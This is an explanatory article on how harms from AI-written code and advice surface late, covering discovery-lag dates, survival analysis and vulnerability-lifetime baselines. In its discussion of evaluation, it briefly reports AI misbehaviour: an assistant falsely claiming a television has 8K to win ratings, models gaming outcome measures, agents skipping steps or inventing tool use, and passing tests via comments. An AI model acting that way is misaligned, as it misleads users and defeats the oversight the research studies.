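# Delayed discovery of harms from AI-generated code and advice

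## How harm from an AI assistant's answer can stay hidden

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, give advice and write software on request. They run on large language models, which are statistical systems that learn from very large collections of text. Programmers in particular now use them routinely. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of professional developers used AI coding tools or planned to.

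Most people judge an answer when they get it, by running the code or deciding whether the advice sounds right. Some answers pass that check and prove harmful weeks or years later. Evaluations of AI assistants usually end when the conversation or task ends, so they can miss these harms. How much they miss depends on how long the flaws stay hidden and whether a careful enough review of the session would have caught them.

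### What an evaluation sees before it stops

A transcript is the full record of one session with an AI system: the prompts, the replies, the tool calls (commands that the system issues to other programs) and the code or text that comes out. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use the word in nearly this sense, for the complete record of one attempt at a test task. A transcript-only evaluation is any assessment that uses only what exists when the session ends, even if someone carries it out a year later.

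Four kinds of evaluation are common, and each has its own stopping point.

| Evaluation | What it observes | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Whether the code gives the expected result on inputs that the test's author chose | When the test run finishes |
| Grader's rubric | Whether the answer meets a list of criteria, in the judgement of a person or another program | When the grader enters a score |
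| User rating | Whether the user liked the answer | When the user rates it, often before acting on it |
| Merge decision | Whether a project's maintainers accept the proposed change | When they accept or reject it |

The merge decision, on whether a proposed code change enters a project, differs from the others in this list because it can come days after the session and adds a human reviewer. But the maintainers still decide before the project's users have used the change, so they see little that a grader with the same code could not.

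Most research on AI-written code stops tracking the code early. *Will It Survive?* (2026) gives two standard examples: Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes the tests, and SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from public projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) sorts the newer work on code changes by AI agents into studies of the review, of the merge decision and of what happens after the merge, and only the last group can observe a delay in discovering harm.

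### The dates in a flaw's life

The discovery lag is the time from when a flaw or a piece of bad advice is put to use until someone recognises it as harmful or wrong. Until then a flaw in working code is a latent defect: present, and unnoticed. To measure the lag one needs two dates, and reports often supply a different pair. At least six are in circulation:

- introduction, when the flaw enters the code or the assistant gives the advice
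- first use, when people start to run the code or act on the advice
- first harm, when somebody is worse off for it
- discovery, when somebody recognises the flaw
- public disclosure, when everyone else can learn of it
- repair, when a corrected version exists or the person changes course

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. Roughly, a fault is a mistake in the program, an error is the wrong internal state that follows when the faulty part runs, and a failure occurs when the user gets the wrong service. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure.

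Security flaws are better recorded than most harms, but many of their dates are still missing. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) searched public, machine-readable records for key dates in the history of 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. They found a disclosure date for 98% of them, a dated fix for 15.7% and a discovery date for 9.6%. They found no dates for when the vulnerabilities were introduced, because the records list affected versions without dates.

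The recorded dates can mislead. All 362 discovery dates came from software distributors (361 from Red Hat), and they mark the day the distributor heard of the flaw. More than half fall after the public disclosure, so those cannot be true discovery dates. The attack dates can also be too late. About two thirds of them mark the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability as under attack. The catalogue of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, opened with 287 entries on a single day in November 2021, but those attacks had begun earlier, in many cases years earlier.

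CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities, are also an unreliable guide to when a flaw was discovered. Somebody can reserve a number long before the entry has any content. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traces an entry for the mail server Apache James that had a number in early August 2017 but was still empty. The corrected version and the announcement both came on 19 October. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of automated vulnerability repair, the exact time of discovery is often unknown and the CVE usually appears after the fix.

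Studies define the "lifetime" of a security flaw differently. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019), a study of Android, measures it from the introduction of the flaw to the patch. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, measures it from the release of the first affected version, since nobody can attack users through code that has not shipped. Both lifetimes end at the patch, so they include the time developers took to write a fix after they knew about the flaw. Readers can easily mistake either figure for the time it took to discover the flaw.

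### A worked example: 42 days in Firecrawl

In 2025 Devin, an AI agent that writes code with little supervision, changed a function in Firecrawl, a popular open-source tool for collecting the contents of websites. The new code passed on a value under the name `cache`, but nothing in the function defined that name. Python looks up such a name only when it runs the line containing it, so the program loaded normally and everything else in it worked, but calling the function caused a crash. Liu and colleagues report that the maintainer removed the undefined name 42 days later.

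The six dates on record are too little evidence to conclude that the bug took 42 days to discover.

| Date | What the record gives |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Day 0, Devin's commit |
| First use | Unknown |
| First harm | Unknown; there may have been none |
| Discovery | Unknown, but no later than day 42 |
| Public disclosure | No later than day 42, since the repair is public |
| Repair | Day 42 |

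The discovery lag was at most 42 days. It could have been as short as an afternoon, if the first person to call the function did so on day 41 and complained.

The titles of the two commits make it less clear how the bug was found. Devin's commit was itself a repair, and its title describes undoing accidental changes to how the program handled `cache`. The title of the commit that removed the bug refers to a different fault, a name clash that stopped the package from loading. The maintainer may have come across the undefined name while fixing something else, in which case it's possible that no user ever encountered it.

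Liu and colleagues detected the bug with a static analyser, a program that checks code without running it. The same check was possible on the day Devin wrote the line. The flaw stayed in the project for six weeks, although it was visible in the transcript throughout.

### Why nobody notices

Firecrawl's bug was triggered by a call to one function among many, but some bugs have much rarer triggers. In December 2024 Devin added a web request to a search tool without setting a time limit on the reply. The code works as long as the search service answers, but if the service stops responding, the program may wait forever. The line was still there when Liu and colleagues checked the latest version of the project. Harm from bad advice can also depend on a rare event. Suppose an assistant assures a homeowner that her insurance covers burst pipes, but the policy excludes houses that stand empty for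 more than thirty days. The mistake costs her nothing until a pipe bursts during a long trip.

Other harms build up gradually and have no single trigger. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) found in *More Code, Less Reuse* that AI agents often write a new function for a job that existing code in the project already does. One duplicate does no damage by itself, but a developer who later corrects a mistake in the original may not know that the copy contains it too. Reviewers in the study reacted positively or neutrally to such changes, so the duplicates accumulate. That they lead to defects is an inference from earlier research on duplicated code. With advice, a saver might follow a recommendation into a fund that charges 1.5% a year when a similar one charges 0.2%. On £10,000 the difference is £130 in the first year, which is easy to overlook, but over thirty years it takes a large part of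 the return.

Finally, people may feel the harm and never trace it to the answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote code that reads a page's details from a file and continues without an error message if anything goes wrong. A user with a damaged file would see an entry with missing details and would probably blame the disk or the original website. The project fixed this within hours, after review comments, but often no one reviews advice. For example, a man might ask an assistant about stomach pain, take the antacid it suggests, and learn from a doctor four months later that he has an ulcer. Unless he mentions the conversation, the doctor has no reason to connect it to the delay, and the man may not do so either.

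These causes lengthen different parts of the timeline. A rare trigger delays the first harm, but discovery can follow within minutes because a crash tends to reveal the faulty line. When nobody connects the harm to the AI's answer, the harm may begin on the first day and its source may never be discovered. Harm that builds up slowly has no obvious start date, so the lag a researcher reports depends on how much damage she requires before counting it as harm.

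### How to read a waiting time

Studies of delay nearly always end before every flaw has been found. To account for the flaws that remain, researchers use survival analysis, a set of methods borrowed from medicine for studying the time until an event such as death. Here the event is discovery, and a flaw "survives" until someone finds it.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher tracks ten flaws in AI-written code, each for up to twelve months from first use. Five are in programs that run every day, and the other five are in programs that run rarely.

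| Flaw | Program runs | Months watched | How the watch ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Daily | 1 | Discovery |
| B | Daily | 2 | Discovery |
| C | Rarely | 3 | Project went private |
| D | Daily | 4 | Discovery |
| E | Daily | 5 | Discovery |
| F | Rarely | 6 | Discovery |
| G | Rarely | 7 | Project went private |
| H | Rarely | 8 | Discovery |
| I | Daily | 12 | Study ended |
| J | Rarely | 12 | Study ended |

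Flaws C, G, I and J are censored: the event had not happened when observation stopped, so only a minimum waiting time is known. As *Variables with time-varying effects and the Cox model*, a paper on breast cancer statistics, points out, such cases still carry information, because the event must come later than the last observation. Throwing them away would bias the answer. The six flaws with a known lag have a median of 4.5 months, and that figure ignores exactly the flaws that were hardest to find. (A catalogue of known flaws would not contain the other four at all, a separate problem with the name of truncation.)

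The Kaplan–Meier method estimates a survival curve using all ten flaws. At each discovery, it calculates the fraction of flaws still under observation that escaped discovery, then multiplies the running product by that fraction.

| Month | Under watch | Escaped discovery | Estimated share still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 4 | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 5 | 6 | 5/6 | 57% |
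| 6 | 5 | 4/5 | 46% |
| 8 | 3 | 2/3 | 30% |

Flaw C counts as hidden up to month 3 and then drops out of the "under watch" column, so that column falls from 9 to 7. The curve falls below one half at month 6, so the estimated median lag is six months. About 30% of flaws stay hidden for more than eight months.

*Survival Analysis Part I*, a medical tutorial, states that the method assumes censored cases have the same prospects as the cases that remain under observation. This assumption can fail for software. If owners tend to withdraw projects that nobody uses any more, the flaws in those projects were already unlikely to be discovered, so censoring them makes the curve fall too fast.

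Researchers compare groups with the hazard ratio, which is the number of events per unit of time in one group divided by the same rate in the other. The daily programs had four discoveries in 24 months of watching (1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 12), or one every six months. The rarely used ones had two in 36 months, or one every eighteen. The hazard ratio is therefore 3, meaning that among flaws that are still hidden, those in daily programs come to light at three times the rate. In the table, only twice as many flaws were found in the daily programs (four out of five, against two out of five), so a hazard ratio of 3 does not mean that three times as many get found.

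This division assumes that each group's rate stays constant over time. Published studies usually fit a Cox model, which drops that assumption and can adjust for other differences between the groups. Either way, a ratio based on six discoveries is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval around the ratio of 3 runs from about 0.5 to 16. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups, so the result is not statistically significant.

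*Will It Survive?* cites an earlier comparison of how long code by AI agents and code by people lasted in a project. Among code still in place, agent code disappeared at a rate 11% higher than human code (a hazard ratio of 1.11), a difference that was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. Developers also remove code for reasons unrelated to flaws, so such a ratio is weak evidence of how quickly anyone discovers a flaw.

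## Three views on whether evaluation can stop at the transcript

People who accept that flaws can stay hidden still disagree about what evaluators should do. Some want to follow AI-written code and advice after people start using it. Others think a better examination at the end of the session can replace this follow-up, because the flaw is already in the output. Sceptics argue that human work has always contained flaws that surface late, so what matters is whether AI work is any different.

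### Follow the outcomes

Companies usually promote AI coding tools by citing how much code they produce. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, cite Google's report that AI produces 75% of its new code, and object that such figures are little evidence of whether the code is reliable, secure or easy to maintain. Benchmarks and acceptance rates have a similar weakness because they don't measure what happens after code is merged. Xia and Miller see the merge as only the start of a contribution's history, so they want to judge a coding agent by the burden it places on the project over time.

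Xia and Miller compare coding tools with medical devices. The makers of a surgical robot must satisfy the US regulator that it is safe and effective before hospitals can use it. Coding tools face no comparable requirement before developers use them on software for banks and hospitals, and most of the scrutiny comes after the code is merged, from people who have already paid for the tool. This comparison supports gathering more evidence before release, whereas Xia and Miller's own method follows code after the merge. The two approaches are compatible if a new tool first goes through a long trial on a few projects.

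Xia and Miller see problems with improving the review instead. Developers used to write code about as fast as colleagues could check it, but AI agents have removed the limit only on the writing. Reviewers who hurry to keep up find fewer defects. If another AI system does the review, the decision rests with the same kind of system that wrote the code, and somebody has to evaluate and secure the reviewer too. Xia and Miller worry that a project that depends on automated review to keep pace will find it very hard to go back, but they don't claim that automated review is worse than human review, which their data cannot settle.

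With advice, the argument for following outcomes is more direct, because an answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the value of an answer to the user by what happens afterwards:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The conversation ends at time k. At each step after that, s is the state of the world, a is what the user does, and r measures how good the result is for her. The factor γ lets later steps count for less, and N has to be large enough for the consequences to arrive. A user who rates the answer at time k can only report what she expects U to be, and the answer has just influenced that expectation. If a company trains its model to earn high ratings, the model may learn to make users optimistic instead of giving them better advice.

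Liang and colleagues work this out for a shopping assistant whose customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The customer scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a set without 8K. If she buys a suitable set, her score is the lowest price of any suitable set divided by what she paid, so she scores 0.8 if she pays £1,000 when an £800 set would do. An assistant that falsely says a set has 8K can get a top rating for a purchase that scores −1.

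However, the assistant in this set-up has a table of the products' true features, which the customer cannot see. A grader with that table could immediately mark the false promise as wrong, so the example is better evidence against user ratings than against transcript-only evaluation. The homeowner with the burst pipe is a harder case. No grader can find the exclusion in the transcript if she never pasted her policy into the conversation.

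### Examine the output better

Someone who knows what to look for can demonstrate in seconds a flaw that took years to discover. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use this principle to build a security benchmark from 144 entries in the CVE catalogue, dated between 2012 and 2025. For each entry, they restore the project to its state just before the fix, remove the faulty code, and have a model rewrite it from a description that doesn't mention any attack or defence. They then build the program, run ordinary tests and replay a known attack, within time limits that total nine minutes.

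One of the tasks comes from libjpeg-turbo, an image library. Its GIF reader did not check for zero-width images, so opening one made the program divide by zero. A model can write a new reader that opens every normal GIF and passes ordinary tests but still lacks the check. Testing it with a zero-width file exposes the flaw immediately.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also replays attacks. Wu and colleagues prefer this to other methods because human review doesn't scale, AI judges can be deceived, and static analysers match patterns in the code without observing what the program does. They found that some existing security tests have the same fault as static analysers, since a solution could pass merely by including certain comments. They therefore check that each of their own tests still fails vulnerable code when the lines of the fix are added only as comments.

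Replaying attacks only works for known ones. Automated reviewers are meant to find new flaws as well, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give a reason to think they can. They argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that producing a correct change often requires a broad search, while refuting one usually takes a few well-aimed guesses and checks. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an example, a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The mistake was easy to miss but obvious once the automated reviewer had pointed it out. Andrew Wesie, chief technology officer of the security firm Theori, adds a practical argument in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. He says automated tools are the only option for line-by-line review, and he would keep people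 for questions of overall design and of which threats matter.

*GAPS* (2025) takes a similar approach to health advice, using a rubric that a program generates from clinical guidelines. It criticizes HealthBench, an earlier test, because people wrote and weighted the criteria by hand, without a clear link to the medical evidence. Tying the criteria to guidelines could also help with harms that appear late. When a guideline is based on trials that followed patients for years, a grader who applies it benefits from that follow-up without repeating it.

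The most general argument is an older one from Ought (2022), a research organisation that proposed supervising how an AI system reaches an answer instead of how things turn out. For long-range forecasts, policy and personal planning, Ought describes outcome data as "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather, and warns that AI systems will learn to game whatever outcome measure their developers choose. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, without having seen similar telescopes succeed. Ought was writing about training, but the reasoning also applies to evaluation.

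Transcripts can contain evidence that results lack. Gritta, Paul and colleagues point out in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* that scoring agents on whether they complete the task can hide skipped steps and invented tool use. If an agent skips a safety check and nothing goes wrong, the outcome data won't show that the check was skipped.

### Compare with human work

In 2019, before AI agents wrote much code, researchers measured how long security flaws lasted in Android. Software projects have long used bug reports and patches to deal with flaws discovered late. On this view, delay alone is no reason to treat AI differently. A project that doesn't track a colleague's change for two years after merging it needs a reason to track an agent's change that long, most naturally evidence that the agent's work is worse or that its flaws take longer to find.

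Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, give grounds for doubting that present studies can supply the evidence, though they don't make that argument about delay themselves. They examine how long lines of code last before someone modifies them, and identify nine choices that researchers have to make in every such study. For example, if somebody inserts a comment above an agent's line, a program that tracks lines by number may record the agent's line as modified, while one that follows the line itself will not. If every line counts equally, one enormous contribution can outweigh hundreds of small ones. If researchers compare agent code in some projects with human code in others, the results partly reflect differences between the projects. Because lines in one project tend to change together, a researcher who treats them as independent will be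 far too confident in the answer.

Each choice is defensible, but depending on which ones they made, Rahman and colleagues could make the same code by Devin look longer-lasting than human code, shorter-lasting or no different. They also warn against reading "no difference" as "equal". In the made-up example with ten flaws, the difference was not significant, but the data were compatible with a very large one. They ask researchers to compare code within the same project, publish the results of many reasonable analyses together, and state the smallest difference that the data could have detected. For now, they advise teams to budget for reviewing and maintaining agent code as they would for human code.

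Equal quality per line wouldn't fully answer Xia and Miller, though. If a team using an agent merges three times as much code at the same rate of flaws, it has three times as many latent defects and no more people to find them, so the defects could take longer to discover.

Rahman and colleagues write only about code, but the same comparison makes sense for advice. The baseline would be whatever the person would otherwise have relied on, such as a doctor, a search engine or a friend.

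### Where the views are compatible

Few of these writers want to rely on one method alone. Xia and Miller want follow-up to complement tests before the merge. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may mistake a clean review for a guarantee. They say that by releasing their reviewer, they learned things about outcomes that they could not get from offline grading.

Better examiners also depend on earlier outcomes. Yu and colleagues can test for the zero-width GIF because somebody found the original flaw after the code was in use. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a model that scores an agent's work before the code leaves the developer's machine. The company trained the model on records of real use and claims that it predicts outcomes with high accuracy, but tested this on its own data.

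Liang and colleagues propose a method between rating the transcript alone and waiting for real outcomes. A language model simulates what the user would do and what would follow, and the evaluator rates the answer after seeing the simulated result. The assistant's claims do not affect the simulated consequences, so false promises no longer raise the rating. This avoids the wait, but it can only catch harms that the simulating model can predict.

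Comparing AI-generated work with human work requires outcome data on both. The practical disagreement is therefore about when an evaluator can stop, especially for new systems, which have no outcomes yet.

### Four questions that divide them

If most harmful flaws were discovered within a few weeks, evaluators could follow outcomes cheaply, and the objection that outcome data arrive too late would lose its force. If the discovery lag were several years, evaluations that end with the session would miss more, but the company might have withdrawn the model before the follow-up was complete. For those who compare AI with human work, the length of the lag matters only relative to the lag for human work.

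If agent code needed more repairs than human code in the same projects, under every reasonable way of measuring it, it would be hard to dismiss the delay as an old problem. If a precise comparison found the two nearly equal, Xia and Miller would still have the argument from volume, but little reason to follow an agent's change more closely than a colleague's. People who build examiners care more about whether agents and humans make different kinds of mistakes, because their tests would need to change if agents made errors that are rare in human code.

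To test how much reviewers can see in the output, one could mix sessions that later led to harm with harmless ones and ask reviewers who don't know which is which to pick out the harmful ones. If they found nearly all of them with few false alarms, most of the waiting for harms to appear would be unnecessary. If they missed many, review at the end of the session could not replace follow-up. Repeating the test with human-written code would show whether flaws in AI-generated code are harder to spot.

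A mixed result seems likely. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) says that a failed security test guarantees a vulnerability, but that tests cannot cover every malicious input. The code also lacks some of the necessary facts, such as Wesie's example of how many requests per second a service should expect. For 8 of the 145 tasks that Yu and colleagues built, experts judged that the security rule could not be inferred from the request, the file, or the relevant code elsewhere in the project.

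A reviewer may also leave a visible flaw unreported. Trębacz and colleagues want their reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

$$pB - V - (1-p)F > 0$$

Suppose a bug would cost $1,000, checking a comment costs $50, and a false alarm costs another $100. A finding with a 60% chance of being right is worth 600 − 50 − 40 = $510, so the reviewer should report it. At 10%, the finding is worth 100 − 50 − 90 = −$40, so the reviewer doesn't report it to the developer. This rule is sensible for a product that people would switch off if it raised too many false alarms. An evaluator who wants to know how many flaws remain should accept more false alarms, as Trębacz and colleagues do when they train models to write code.

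Whether outcomes can be measured soon enough to be useful depends largely on proxy outcomes, which are early measurements used in place of later ones. If repairs in the first month reliably predicted serious failures two years later, a month of follow-up might be enough, and Ought's objection about cost would weaken. If early signals predicted little, a company with a new model would have to rely on examining the model's output. Ought's worry about gaming applies to proxies too, since an agent could avoid early repairs by writing code that is rarely used. Comparing agents' work with people's also requires a proxy that means the same thing for both. If agents tend to finish a task in several quick steps where a person takes one, a count of early changes would make their code look faulty when it was only unfinished.

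## How long flaws in ordinary software go unnoticed, and whether AI bug-finding shortens the wait

Whether flaws in AI-written code stay hidden unusually long depends on how long flaws in human-written code go unnoticed. Published figures for human-written code range from about ten months to more than four years. They differ partly because researchers studied different software, and partly because hardly anyone records when a flaw enters a program.

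### Dating a flaw from its repair

Most software projects keep a history of every change to every line, so researchers can start at the repair and work backwards. The usual method, SZZ, takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It has three steps:

1. Find the commit (a recorded change to the code) that repaired the flaw.
2. List the lines that the repair changed or deleted.
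3. Look up which earlier commit last touched those lines, and treat it as the origin.

The flaw's lifespan is the time between the commit that introduced it and the commit that fixed it. Suppose a developer writes a faulty line in March 2019, a colleague re-indents the file in June 2021, and somebody corrects the line that September. A simple version of SZZ identifies the re-indentation as the source of the flaw and reports a lifespan of three months instead of thirty. Better versions skip cosmetic changes, but they are still unreliable when a repair only adds lines, because there is no old line to trace. This can happen when the flaw is a missing check, like the one in libjpeg-turbo's GIF reader. Developers also sometimes hide a problem with a workaround, in which case the trace probably leads to the wrong commit.

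Some flaws have no single origin. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, describe one CVE that covers missing checks in several Linux Bluetooth drivers. Five commits introduced the flaw over eight years. Another Linux flaw appeared in 2015, and about a year later a developer removed it while tidying the code, without labelling the change as a security fix. A new feature brought the flaw back six months later, and it was fixed within a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the first origin to the last repair, including the months when the newest version was free of the flaw, because many users run "stable" versions that take only critical patches and probably never got the accidental fix. Multiple origins seem to be common. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a study of 3,663 vulnerabilities, found that on average four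 or more commits contributed to each one.

Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that automatic tracing is unreliable for any one flaw but can give a good average for a large sample. They checked this on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins researchers and maintainers had already identified. They left out Linux flaws older than the project's current version history, since those would all appear to date from the day that history begins.

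A large share of cases also drops out before a lifespan can be calculated. In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) studied bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source projects, meaning it feeds them automatically generated inputs until something goes wrong. They began with 44,102 reports. For 30,947 of them, the service had recorded a range of commits containing the fix, and Keller and colleagues could identify a single fix in 10,129 cases. They ended with lifespans for 8,048 bugs, or 18% of the reports. Because SZZ starts from a fix, all lifespans calculated with it also leave out unfixed bugs, which may be much older.

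### Why the baselines differ

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, started from the 80,741 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and kept those that linked to a repair in a public code history. That left 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects. A third of the flaws had entered the code more than three years before the repair. Later researchers usually compare their results with the study's median of 438 days from introduction to repair, which Keller and colleagues quote. This is a median of project medians, so a small project with one recorded vulnerability counts as much as Linux with hundreds. According to Alexopoulos and colleagues, Li and Paxson's method gives only a lower bound on each flaw's age. The recorded repair date can also be too early, because 7% of the security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

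Alexopoulos and colleagues measured 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 popular projects written mostly in C or C++. The mean lifetime was about four years, with wide variation between projects: about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, an encryption library. They found that an exponential curve describes the lifetimes fairly well. With a mean of four years, the share of flaws still in the code after t years is

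$$S(t) = e^{-t/4}$$

Half of the flaws are repaired within 4 × ln 2, or about 2.8 years, so the median is well below the mean. This explains part of the gap between "four years" and "438 days", though the two samples would still differ if both reported medians. The curve also gives a rough idea of what a follow-up study would catch, with about 6% of flaws repaired within 90 days of entering the code and about 22% within a year. Those percentages are too high, because the curve leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

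GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) gives the longest of the well-known figures: a typical vulnerability goes undisclosed for 218 weeks and is fixed 4.4 weeks later. GitHub looked at packages, which are components that other programs reuse, in six programming ecosystems. Notices about vulnerable packages often list "version X and earlier" as affected, and GitHub counted every such version. It acknowledges in a footnote that the result "likely skews long", because developers often introduced the flaw in a version much closer to the fixed one.

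That concession matters because *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* found that such wording is almost always wrong if taken literally. The study avoided projects that habitually report this way. It also dropped records that listed a single affected version, because usually somebody had entered only the current version, which would have made lifetimes look too short. For cryptographic libraries with better records, the median lifetime was 4.18 years. This equals GitHub's figure of 218 weeks but does not confirm it, because the two studies cover different software and OpenSSL, one of the libraries behind the 4.18 years, had unusually long-lived flaws in Alexopoulos and colleagues' data.

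Keller and colleagues report one of the shorter estimates, a median lifespan of 324 days for bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. They compare this with Li and Paxson's 438 days and infer that fuzzing finds bugs sooner. The comparison is weak because the projects differ and only 21% of the fuzzing bugs were security-related. Fuzzers also detect particular kinds of failure. Among bugs in projects with suitable CVE records, only 9.2% matched the type of any vulnerability in the same project's records. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities, the type that fuzzers are best at finding, did not drop significantly after projects adopted fuzzing.

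| Study | Sample | Figure | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects | 438 days (median of project medians) | Lower bound on age; small projects count as much as large ones |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 projects | About 4 years (mean) | Few projects; a mean is higher than a median here |
| GitHub | Packages in six programming ecosystems | 218 weeks ("typical") | Includes versions that may never have had the flaw |
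| Keller and colleagues | 8,048 bugs from OSS-Fuzz | 324 days (median) | Mostly bugs without security consequences |

The age of the code also matters, because a flaw cannot be older than the code it is in. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaw lifetimes closely follow the general age of a project's code. A fair baseline for AI-written code would therefore have to be human code of the same age from the same projects, which none of these studies provides. In all of them, though, security flaws in human code commonly last a year or more, which supports the sceptics' point about delay.

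Three of the four figures measure the time until a flaw was fixed, not until it was found, but the difference is usually small compared with the years the flaw existed. In the OSS-Fuzz data, for example, developers responded to a new report after a median of two days.

Public disclosure dates are a less reliable guide to when a flaw was discovered. Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, examined 20,951 CVEs for which the project's own records showed earlier activity, such as a bug report or a fix. In 15.4% of them, the earliest trace came at least a year before disclosure. A manual review of 94 of these slow cases found a median of 9 days to the patch but 619 days to disclosure. Often nobody had reported the flaw to the national vulnerability database, or the developers had misjudged its severity. Using the CVE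 date as the discovery date in such a case would add well over a year to the time the flaw appeared to go unnoticed.

### What changed when AI systems began to search

By 2026 AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in large numbers. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) collected the evidence in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. They conclude that by October 2025 AI agents had found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human help. The most capable model in their review, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found severe flaws in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Outside firms assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6%.

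If AI were shortening the time between a flaw's introduction and its discovery, there should be signs of it in public vulnerability records. Lbath and colleagues compared a decade of these records. They counted 89,749 new CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count almost quadrupled, from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The share rated Critical or High, the top two severity grades, rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% for July to October 2026.

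It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. Records that credit an AI system with the discovery went from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. Even if none of the added records would have existed without AI, they would account for only about 4% of the total increase. The true share could be far larger, because most records don't name the tool and more than half don't name any finder. Lbath and colleagues point to a change in who reports flaws. Records that companies and projects publish about their own software rose 2.8 times, after years in which they had never grown by more than 1.3 times. Records from third parties, such as bug bounty programmes, rose 1.6 times. Owners always had access to their code, so the sudden jump in their records suggests new tools. They may also have decided to search harder, perhaps for fear that attackers would use the same tools.

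Among severe bugs whose age is known, developers and researchers reported those at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of that increase follows the general rise in records. October's total was more than four times the 2025 monthly average, so reports of old bugs would have risen several times over even if their share had stayed the same. Their share also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Part of that rise might have happened without AI, since the average age of the vulnerabilities that developers fix was already rising, along with the age of the code, when Alexopoulos and colleagues measured it. Lbath and colleagues know the bug's age for most records about the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, but for only 2 to 3% of other records.

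The time vendors take to fix a reported flaw has barely changed. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software vendors, gives them 120 days to publish a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter is 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 cases. Since the yearly medians all fall just under the limit, the deadline may affect the pace more than the difficulty of the work does. No case in the sample credits an AI system, and the medians cover only flaws that vendors fixed, so they would not reveal a growing backlog. Some reports in Chrome's public tracker do name an AI system. In 2026, Chrome's developers fixed those reports in a median of 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general.

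The time from disclosure to attack shows no clear trend either. Lbath and colleagues used CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities under attack and found a median of 2 to 5 days between the CVE record and the listing in every year since 2022. But the security company VulnCheck, which keeps its own catalogue, reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

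The two results are compatible, because Lbath and colleagues count only vulnerabilities that CISA listed within 90 days, while slower cases make up a large part of VulnCheck's median. Attacks may therefore have sped up among the slower cases but not among the fast ones. In VulnCheck's data, the share of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited by the day of publication even fell, from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. Faster attacks would not necessarily be due to AI. Lbath and colleagues cite figures from the security firm Mandiant in which the mean time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

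All of these intervals begin after somebody has found the flaw. They have stayed stable, which shows that vendors and attackers have not changed pace much, but we can learn little from this about how long flaws go undiscovered.

### Reports that nobody acts on

A discovered flaw is still dangerous until somebody fixes it, and many flaws found by AI remain unfixed. Lbath and colleagues compared how often reports lead to a fix in different programmes.

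| Programme | How reports reach developers | Predates AI bug-finding | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Built into the project's own workflow | Yes | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero, Google's security researchers | Selected reports | Yes | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | No | 87 | 94% |
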